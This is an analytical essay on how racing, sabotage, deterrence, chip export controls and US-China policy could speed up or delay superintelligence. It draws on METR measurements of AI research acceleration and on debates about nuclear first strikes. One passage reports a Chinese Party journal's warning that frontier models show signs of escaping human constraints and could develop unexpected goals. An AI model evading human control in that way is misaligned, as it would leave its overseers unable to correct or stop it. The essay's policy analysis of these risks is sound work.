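# How Deterrence, Delay and International Norms Could Affect When Superintelligence Arrives

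## Superintelligence, the race and its later stages

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet, but several companies are trying to build one, and some of their leaders expect to succeed within years. The timing will depend partly on engineering and partly on how states and companies respond to one another. A government that expects a rival to build it first can race, threaten to sabotage the rival's project, slow down in the hope that others will follow, or negotiate limits. Any of these could hasten or delay superintelligence, and the effect may not be the one the government wants.

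*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the best-known strategic treatment of superintelligence, defines the term in nearly the same words as above. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The paper cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts put even odds on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecast dates have quickly moved earlier since then, and many researchers now expect AGI within a decade. The time from AGI to superintelligence is perhaps more important for strategy than when AGI arrives, because a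 short gap would leave other states little time to react.

### Self-improvement and the value of a lead

The usual reason for expecting a short step is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. A company uses its best model to write training code, run experiments and find faults, so the next model arrives sooner. That model then does the same work faster or takes on work its predecessor could not do. Rendall and colleagues add that AI can also speed up its own progress through hardware, since it can help design and manufacture chips, and better AI attracts money to buy more of them.

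A loop of this kind does not necessarily speed up, because new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Suppose AI does all the research. If doubling the total research effort to date more than doubles the AI's ability to do research, each round takes less time than the one before. If it less than doubles that ability, each round takes longer and the acceleration fades. Nobody knows which will be true of the later rounds.

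If self-improvement speeds up progress, the same lead in time becomes a larger gap in capability. A developer's lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability, which can be measured by the length of task its systems can handle. Suppose two developers are on the same path, six months apart. If task length doubles every seven months, the leader's systems can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the follower's. If it doubles every 3.6 months, they can handle tasks about 3.2 times as long.

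The lead can also grow. If the leader's AI doubles its pace of research while the follower keeps to the old pace, a six-month lead becomes twelve months after half a year. The extreme outcome is a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. But followers have AI too, and they can copy or steal the leader's work. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

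### Where the race stood in late 2026

In the later stages of the race, AI does a large share of AI research and the leaders believe superintelligence may be only years away. The leading American companies were entering this period by the end of 2026, according to outside tests and their own records.

The best-known outside test comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It uses the 50% time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put Claude Opus 4.5 at a little over five hours. It gave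 a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and of 131 days for models released since 2023. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

METR's estimate of the doubling time deserves more trust than its estimates of the time horizons in hours. METR acknowledged in January that it had timed humans on only five of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) carried such uncertainties through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

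Even so, forecasters have had trouble keeping up. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks a new model was measured at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, raised the guess to more than 100 hours. November's figure of 27 hours, which came from different tasks, is much closer to the first guess.

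OpenAI is using its AI systems to help build more AI. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), dated September, announced an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that in October agents (AI systems that work through a task on their own) completed without help 46 percent of the delegated research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent.

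Some of that rise may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, rather than from better models. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed over those months. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

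METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI progress. A small team spent 11 weeks on internal data about models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take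 part of the conclusion on trust.

Readers drew very different conclusions about the date. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra wrote that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the assessment in much the same way. He wrote that full recursive self-improvement was possibly less than a year off, but that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

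The technologist Ramez Naam looked instead at what OpenAI and Google disclose about real work inside their companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculated that, at an 80 percent success rate, extrapolations from METR's benchmark overstate the length of task AI can handle by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. Naam's comparison and METR's assessment can both be right, because research can go twice as fast even if the systems that speed it up still fail at most long and messy assignments.

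The timing of superintelligence depends heavily on how far AI's gains extend beyond work that a computer can check. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found acceleration on three measures, all of them in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes training easier. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, which requires judgment, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). There is therefore good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but much weaker evidence that the speed-up will lead to superintelligence by any particular year, since choosing what to study is itself part of research. People inside the companies are nonetheless acting as though superintelligence may arrive soon. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,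 said in September that he hoped the industry would slow down, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

### Who can move the date, and how

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the strongest models, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. The US and Chinese governments can fund these companies, regulate them, or cut off what they need. Above all, the companies need compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, which comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. This makes chip suppliers part of the race, particularly Taiwan, which is central to chip production. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the chips to uranium in the nuclear age.

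States with no AI industry of their own could also cause a delay. Hendrycks and colleagues describe means of sabotage ranging from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres, and such states could attempt either.

An arrival date can move in three different ways, and a measure that works through one of them may do nothing through the others.

Progress in capability can slow because developers have less compute or choose to use it elsewhere. The resulting delay depends on how much progress remains before superintelligence. Halving the pace adds two years if superintelligence would otherwise be two years away, but only six months if it would be six months away. The delay also depends on whether the whole field slows or only one model. When OpenAI put new restrictions on its Astra model in August 2026, Astra's use of chips for the affected training fell, but work on other models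 offset about 85 percent of that fall.

A company may finish a system and not release it, which postpones its effects on everyone outside the company. But the company's own researchers can still use the system to help build its successor. Holding back a release therefore delays superintelligence only if the company also restricts internal use, or if the lost revenue shrinks the next round of training.

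Finally, a project can end because an enemy destroys it or its owners abandon it. If the leading project ends, superintelligence arrives when the runner-up finishes, so the delay is roughly the length of the lead. If the lead is a few months, an act of war gains little time. The delay is longer if the runner-up had relied on copying the leader, or if whatever stopped the first project also stops the second.

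### Three terms from nuclear strategy

Most arguments about how states might use these levers borrow from the Cold War, and nuclear missiles illustrate all three of the main terms.

Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening a response that would make it not worth taking. A country that could still launch missiles after absorbing a nuclear attack gives its enemy a reason not to attack. The threat works only if the enemy believes that the missiles would survive and that the country would fire them.

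A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe and provoke them to respond. For example, a country may build a missile shield only for defense, but the shield weakens its rival's ability to retaliate, so the rival builds more missiles to overcome it. Rendall and colleagues expect the same between states that pursue superintelligence, because no state can be sure what the others would do with it.

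Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. Inspectors and satellites can count missiles, but AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues observe. Estimates of what a given system can do are imprecise and often wrong, so any treaty would have to count something else.

### Limits outside the laboratory

The main argument against a sudden arrival is that people, organisations and physical things set the pace. Its best-known defenders include the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan concede a good deal to the other side. They call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take recursive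 self-improvement seriously. But they hold that how fast society is transformed will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on progress in capability.

They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs must still go through clinical trials that take years. They also ask how institutions could make this testing faster. Rendall and colleagues report a similar objection from sceptics in international relations, that even the most brilliant idea must get through procurement and production before it changes anything.

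The argument so far concerns the effects of superintelligence, and someone could accept all of it and still expect superintelligence next year. Kapoor and colleagues' second argument bears on when it will arrive. Most tests of progress towards self-improvement use tasks with checkable answers, and the researchers see a "growing chasm" between performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

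Work that AI does not speed up limits how much faster research can go overall. If AI cut the time for four-fifths of research work to zero and left the last fifth unchanged, research would go only five times faster. OpenAI's September report similarly predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and that compute may become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease. METR did not find an obvious bottleneck at Anthropic, which is evidence against the argument that such limits will hold back research in the coming year. It is weaker evidence about later years, because the gains METR measured came largely on well-defined tasks.

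The two arguments have different consequences for states. If research itself hits these limits, superintelligence comes later for everyone. If only the effects of superintelligence hit them, a system could exist in a data centre well before it produced weapons or factories that upset the balance of power. Rivals would then have time to respond without striking first, but they would have to believe they had it. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a first strike can make a state quick to strike in a crisis even when the fear is unjustified.

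## What a state would gain by being first

The case for racing to superintelligence and the case for threatening anyone who races both rest on the premise that the first state to have it could dominate all the others. American leaders often speak as if this were settled. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. Some formal models include this premise. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, the winner gains "absolute domination" over the runner-up.

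The prize for being first is a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, under which an actor has this advantage if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that this can require much more than the power to destroy, and that how much it requires depends on the opposition. A technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so now. Because today's opposition includes nuclear powers, Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* offers a practical test, which is whether a state can disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

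Hendrycks and colleagues divide the possible gains into two tiers. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could project power widely and subdue its adversaries, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it. The paper's examples include next-generation drones and a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would also escape nuclear retaliation, perhaps by finding every submarine and mobile missile launcher or by building a missile defence that nothing gets through. Only the second tier is a decisive strategic advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues think sole possession of superintelligence might make a nation as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs.

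To reach the second tier, a lead in AI must become a lead in research, and the research must produce much better weapons or much greater wealth. The weapons or wealth must then give the leader power over a nuclear-armed rival before the rival catches up.

### From better AI to weapons and wealth

Better AI should mean better research, at least where researchers can do the work on a computer, but turning research into weapons is harder. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree with one another about much of what follows in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. The research organisation RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the collection's papers from specialists in AI and security.

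One contributor, the political scientist James Fearon, is among the sceptics who point out that procurement and production are slow. Even with a brilliant AI design for drone swarms, the armed forces would still face thousands of decisions about how to use them, and the people making them have different goals and information they do not share. He concludes that the largest military gains may go to whichever state reorganises its defence industry best, which depends more on government and society than on AI.

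Pimpale (2026), a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects much faster change in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. Pimpale argues that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, even without better robots, because so much aerospace work is mental. The launch companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace devote 28 to 48 percent of their spending to research and development, and another 21 to 22 percent to administration and sales.

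These figures support a smaller saving than Pimpale predicts. If AI cut both categories to zero, 31 to 51 percent of the spending would remain, so costs would fall only by a factor of two to three. The rest of the predicted saving would have to come from manufacturing and components. Pimpale expects some savings there. For example, a star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

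A state could become dominant by growing richer, without new weapons. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the country in front pulls further ahead, whereas two economies growing at the same steady rate keep the same ratio. Forethought asks whether the leader in AI could outgrow the rest of the world in this way, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norms. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest this might begin with AI agents doing the work of skilled employees, which would make a country's economic power depend on how many advanced chips it has rather than how many people.

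Forethought sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop this. Wealth has also given countries surprisingly little power over nuclear states. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic weight but can force it to do very little.

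### Whether superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence

Fearon argues that the second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, changed contests between great powers from tests of strength into auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. To win by strength instead, a state with superintelligence would have to destroy its rival's weapons, stop the order to fire them, or intercept them in flight.

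Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, and the search area covers tens of millions of square miles. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. But the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers. The attacker would also have to find every submarine at the same moment, since a single one may carry as many as 200 warheads. If a rival has ten at sea and the attacker has an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all ten is only 60 percent.

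AI is more likely to succeed at finding mobile launchers on land, because it could search satellite images much faster than human analysts. But cheap countermeasures would help hide these launchers too. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who appeared on the podcast with Winter-Levy, mentioned nets over roads and decoy vehicles.

Missile defence would have to stop whatever survived. According to Winter-Levy, the United States might spend $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that could perhaps block North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's. Interceptors in orbit have to cover the whole planet, because nobody knows where a launch will come from. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an online forum, estimates that reliably destroying one modern North Korean missile would take more than 1,600 of them. Even a perfect missile defence would leave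 other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon mentions smuggling, and Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo.

The effect of cyberattacks is the most uncertain. An AI that broke into a rival's command network might delay the order to retaliate, giving the attacker more time to hunt for submarines and launchers. But some forces can retaliate without a new order. British submarines carry a letter of instructions from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country.

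Fearon's most general point is that nobody could rehearse a first strike. It would involve thousands of uncertain steps that all had to work the first time, against an enemy trying to deceive the attacker. AI could run simulations, but the attacker would have no real data to check them against, so it would be very hard to assure a president that the plan would work.

### Replies to Fearon

The greatest difficulty for Fearon's argument may be that countermeasures take time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that strategic defence systems usually take a very long time to modify, so a sharp acceleration in science could leave a state permanently behind, although it also suggests that constant innovation could probably preserve some means of retaliation. Winter-Levy accepts that the outcome depends on whether AI progress becomes military advantage faster than rivals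 adapt. If it does, rivals are vulnerable for a time. A rival that would notice thousands of new satellites might not notice that software had become much better at interpreting images from existing ones.

Pimpale disputes the assumption that countermeasures are cheap. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker can always afford to overwhelm the defence. If AI reduces the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defence gains the advantage. But this example assumes that interceptors become a hundred times cheaper. The tenfold saving that Pimpale forecasts would only make the two prices equal, and the attacker could still add decoys.

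A first strike may also not need to destroy every warhead. China has about 600, so a strike that destroyed 90 percent of them would leave about 60. Winter-Levy said most academic specialists think that would still be enough to deter an attack. US policy has long put more value on limiting the damage, since losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Deterrence would therefore depend partly on how much damage a leader would accept, which no technology can determine.

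A leading state might avoid the contest by making demands too small to be worth a nuclear war. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons mainly give a state time, which helps only if the state can use it to improve its own AI and protect its arsenal. On this view, the United States could probably not overcome China's deterrent, because China has an AI industry. Russia has almost none, so its economy and weapons would gradually become obsolete, leaving its nuclear forces as its only source of influence. Fearon would answer that Russia could still threaten nuclear war over anything it cared about enough. The essay concedes that nobody can predict which small demand would provoke a nuclear war.

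The last reply is that people cannot know what a superintelligence could do. Rendall and colleagues compare people who try to work it out to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon calls this way of arguing "Calvinball", after a comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules. If AI could do anything that physics allows, he writes, racing for it would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. His argument is a good reason not to base policy on the assumption of unlimited powers, but it does not show that superintelligence would lack them.

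Fearon is more convincing about a sudden strike on a large nuclear power that has its own advanced AI. His case is weaker for a state without such AI, which could lose its position slowly and never face a single demand that justified nuclear war. He also largely accepts the lower tier of dominance. He thinks the first state to use AI well on the battlefield might seize territory that is not vital to a nuclear-armed opponent, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

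A state also might not use a decisive advantage if it had one. For several years after 1945 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it did not use them to subdue the Soviet Union. It later lost wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan to much weaker opponents.

### How long a lead would last

All these routes take time, and a rival can use that time to copy the leader. Brundage, an AI policy researcher, reports that the leading companies are years away from reliably keeping out the most capable state hackers, so he expects other countries to stay close behind the United States, limited mainly by how much computing power they have to run what they steal. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, thinks China may prefer to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans reach AGI first and then putting the technology to better use.

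This might change once AI does the research. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks would then stop, because no human employees would know the important secrets and no human spies could join the team. The commenter also expects the leader's AI to be much better at stopping cyberattacks. RAND describes a similar disagreement among economists and strategists. Some expect rivals to imitate and invest until an early lead in AGI disappears, as has happened with earlier technologies, while others think a leader could use AGI to entrench its position permanently.

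A lead in AI is decisive only if it lasts long enough to be turned into power. The Trump administration estimated that its planned missile shield, Golden Dome, would take three years to build, which the forum essay considers generous. A follower six months behind would reach the leader's present level of AI with two and a half years of construction still to go. For the shield to be decisive, the leader would need AI that greatly shortened construction, or a lead that kept growing. Secret software could be ready much sooner than a missile shield, so a short lead would matter most in cyberattack and intelligence analysis.

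### Acting on fear

States may act on the premise even if it is false. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than its actual capabilities. A government convinced that a rival will soon be able to disarm it has a motive to sabotage or attack the rival's AI projects, even if such a strike is unlikely. Even the "mere impression" that an adversary can locate a state's nuclear weapons could undermine deterrence, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025). Pimpale expects frightened states to build more warheads and rely more on launching them at the first warning of attack. These steps would make an accidental war more likely whether or not anyone achieved dominance.

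Sarah Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether reaching AGI quickly would be safer. Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when no state knows how far its rivals have got, and that getting through it quickly would leave less time for a fatal misjudgement. Brundage replies that speed is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and governments have only weeks to understand changes that once took years.

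Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress in 2026 looks much closer to Brundage's timetable. Kreps's proposal also depends on rivals being able to track each other's progress through published tests and similar signals. At present the companies do much of their most important work on unreleased models, so a faster race could easily be more secretive.

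Mueller advises a country in the lead not to exaggerate what AGI would do for its armed forces, because this would frighten its rivals for no benefit. But the public hears much more from AI companies than from the government on this subject, and large claims help the companies attract investors.

### A weaker reason to hurry

If the winner takes everything, finishing a month late is as bad as finishing ten years late, and a government may accept almost any risk to finish a month sooner. If nuclear weapons still protect the loser, a country that finishes second may lose wealth, influence and perhaps a disputed territory, but it would keep its independence. It can therefore give up some speed for safety. Fearon concludes that states have less reason to take "costly or extreme policy measures" out of fear that a rival will get there first. They could spend some of the money meant for the race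 on better-hidden missiles and more secure command systems, which would help them no matter who won, though rivals might respond by building more weapons of their own.

A weaker premise still leaves some pressure. If nuclear weapons only buy time, the United States and China both need to stay near the frontier to use that time well. But staying near the frontier is less demanding than reaching superintelligence first, and if both states want only to keep up, they could both slow down without either losing. However, neither can see exactly where the other stands, so each may speed up to be safe.

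## Whether the United States and China are racing to superintelligence

Whether a country needs to hurry depends on what its rival is trying to do, but "race" can mean three different competitions. In the first, companies compete to sell AI, and governments help them because they want the growth that comes from using it. In the second, armed forces compete to put AI into weapons, intelligence and command. The third is a dash for superintelligence, in which a government tries to build it before its rival because it expects the winner to dominate. The United States and China are clearly competing commercially and militarily. There is much less evidence that either government is directing a dash for superintelligence, although American companies are attempting one with their government's approval.

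People who promote the idea of a race often treat different kinds of competition as one. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) describes experts and industry leaders who think the United States and China are competing to make research breakthroughs, control technical standards and reach superintelligence. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), by the historian Niall Ferguson, instead distinguishes a race between a handful of companies from one between two superpowers, with only money and physical limits to restrain them.

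Of the ways the United States and China compete over AI, only a race to superintelligence would end with a single winner. A country that is late to sell AI can still win customers, and one whose drones are a year behind can catch up. In 2022 Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent weapons, and in 2023 the Pentagon began a programme to field thousands of cheap drones to counter China's larger numbers. Neither effort needs superintelligence, so neither is good evidence that its government expects a single winner.

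### What Washington wants

The clearest official call for the United States to race came in 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Rendall and colleagues report that it recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, a reference to the secret program that built the first atomic bombs. According to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*, Hendrycks and colleagues opposed the idea in 2025, arguing that China would not passively accept a U.S. attempt to gain exclusive control of superintelligence and might retaliate with a cyberattack. Two years after the commission's recommendation, private companies rather than a federal project are building the strongest American models.

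The Trump administration talks about an AI race but has no government project to build superintelligence. In July 2025, at an event called "Winning the AI Race", Trump said that America had started the race and would win it. In its March 2026 proposals for AI legislation, the White House referred to a national strategy of "global AI dominance" and asked Congress not to create a new regulator. In May Trump postponed an order on government review of new models, telling reporters that it might get in the way of America's lead. In June he signed a version that Ferguson describes as watered down. It asks companies to submit powerful models voluntarily, 30 days before release.

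Trump held to this position in September, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said the industry should slow down. *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports his view that winning the race would itself help deal with the risks. Two weeks later he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and should not work with China on the technology, because "we're leading by a lot", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

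The Trump administration's use of the term "super intelligence" makes its aims look more specific than they are. In September, Trump told the United Nations that American documents would call AI "super intelligence" (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026). An executive order followed on September 29 and gave regulators 60 days to write a legal definition (*Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Since the term replaces "artificial intelligence", it can now refer to an ordinary chatbot. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). This is a task force on AI, and its creation does not show that the government has begun to build superintelligence.

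Some of the US government's actions do not fit a race to superintelligence. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. But the country can race without a government project while several American companies are trying to build superintelligence and the government declines to slow them.

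### What Beijing wants

China's official line is that AI should be both fast and safe. Xi told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that AI, like a fine horse, should run "both fast and steady". *Let the Thousand-Mile Horse of AI Run Both Fast and Steady* (2026), a commentary explaining Xi's phrase on the website of the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, attributes speed to home-grown technology, strong industry and wide use. It gives examples such as robots on production lines but does not mention superintelligence.

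Other official writing sounds more competitive. Yu (2026), the head of a government research academy, cites Xi's view that faster AI development is a strategic question for China. *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a survey by *Qiushi* and a state research institute, places China in the "first tier" of AI and at a "critical window". Both texts could describe a race for industrial leadership as easily as a race to superintelligence. According to the newsletter Sinification's introduction to Di's *China’s AI Strategy*, China's leadership has so far favoured putting AI to practical use, in contrast to America's "messianic pursuit of superintelligence".

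Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and China does not talk in public as if it were trying to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that the story of a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Public behaviour is limited evidence, since a government that wanted to surprise its rival would hide the attempt. But a secret project would need many advanced chips, which China is short of, and would have to take them from companies that are using them openly.

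The strongest evidence that official thinking may be changing came a month later, in a *Qiushi* article published on November 16. In *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The article adds that during an "intelligence explosion", meaning very rapid recursive self-improvement, AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

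The article calls for international cooperation and blames unnamed countries for damaging trust with repeated export controls. It does not propose slowing down, and it is not a declaration of policy. Other official texts from the same months express less alarm. A September essay by the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six main risks from AI, as Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. Social stability came first and human extinction did not appear, Thorbecke (2026) noted in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*. On December 1, the *People's Daily* published Zhang's *Speeding Up the Building of a Safe and Controllable AI Development System* (2026), which calls for monitoring and human control at every stage of an AI system's life but does not call for a slower pace either. Zhang heads a provincial academy, so the piece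 is weak evidence of what the leadership thinks.

The *Qiushi* article could be a sign that China will seek limits on AI or that it will race. Officials who fear an intelligence explosion have a reason to want limits on it. They also have a new reason to fear that the Americans will reach one first, a reason they would not have if they saw AI as just another industrial tool. The Party press was still publishing that older view in June, when Yang (2026) argued in *What We Need More as AI Grows Stronger* that AI is a new kind of production tool and nothing like a "digital life form".

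Chinese companies speak more freely about superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive presented a "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence" in 2025, according to NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs also suggests that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but have not yet taken superintelligence seriously. If so, they may start recursive self-improvement without thinking of it as a dash to superintelligence. That would not make the process slower, although a company that expects only better products has less reason to stake everything on it.

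### How far behind Chinese models are

One way to measure the gap is to give the best models from both countries the same tests. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a comparison in which an American model beat DeepSeek V3.1, then the best Chinese model, by 20 percent in software engineering and by roughly a factor of ten in some cybersecurity tests. DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025, so those scores are out of date, and they do not measure how long China would need to catch up.

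Researchers estimate the American lead in months by finding when American models first reached the level Chinese models have reached now. Epoch AI did this in January 2026 with an index that combines many benchmarks. It found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. In May, according to Fudan University, Anthropic warned that Chinese laboratories could narrow the gap to only a few months by exploiting loopholes in export controls, renting computing power abroad and copying American models. This forecast came from a company that competes with those laboratories and wants tighter controls.

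A seven-month lag is consistent with both Trump's claim to be leading "by a lot" and China's claim to be in the first tier. At the 3.6-month doubling time METR reported in November, that lag means American models can handle tasks almost four times as long as Chinese models can.

Public scores could be wrong in either direction about who would win a race to superintelligence. They leave out models that companies keep for their own use, and the leading American companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. They may also overstate the abilities of laboratories that rely on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Distillation can bring a follower close to the leader without giving it the ability to go further alone. Size is an even poorer guide, because a larger model is not necessarily more capable. State media report that China's Kimi K3 is the largest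 open-source model in the world, with 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model (Chen and Gu, 2026, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*).

### Chip controls as a way to keep a lead

Export controls are the United States' main tool for lengthening its lead. The government requires licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and the United States and its allies restrict sales of the machines used to make those chips. A company with half as many chips needs roughly twice as long to complete the same training run. It must also choose between training, experiments and serving customers.

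A ban on chip sales works slowly, because buyers keep the chips they already have. Chinese companies can also get around it by renting the same chips in data centres in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 addresses this by requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A rule on renting can have an effect within weeks, because a company that loses access loses computing power it was already using.

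The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). If each release still improved on the last by as much as before, Moonshot would make six months' worth of progress in a year, and a seven-month lag would grow to thirteen months over that year. The slowdown could be smaller, since the rule allows for licences and the company would look for other ways to get chips.

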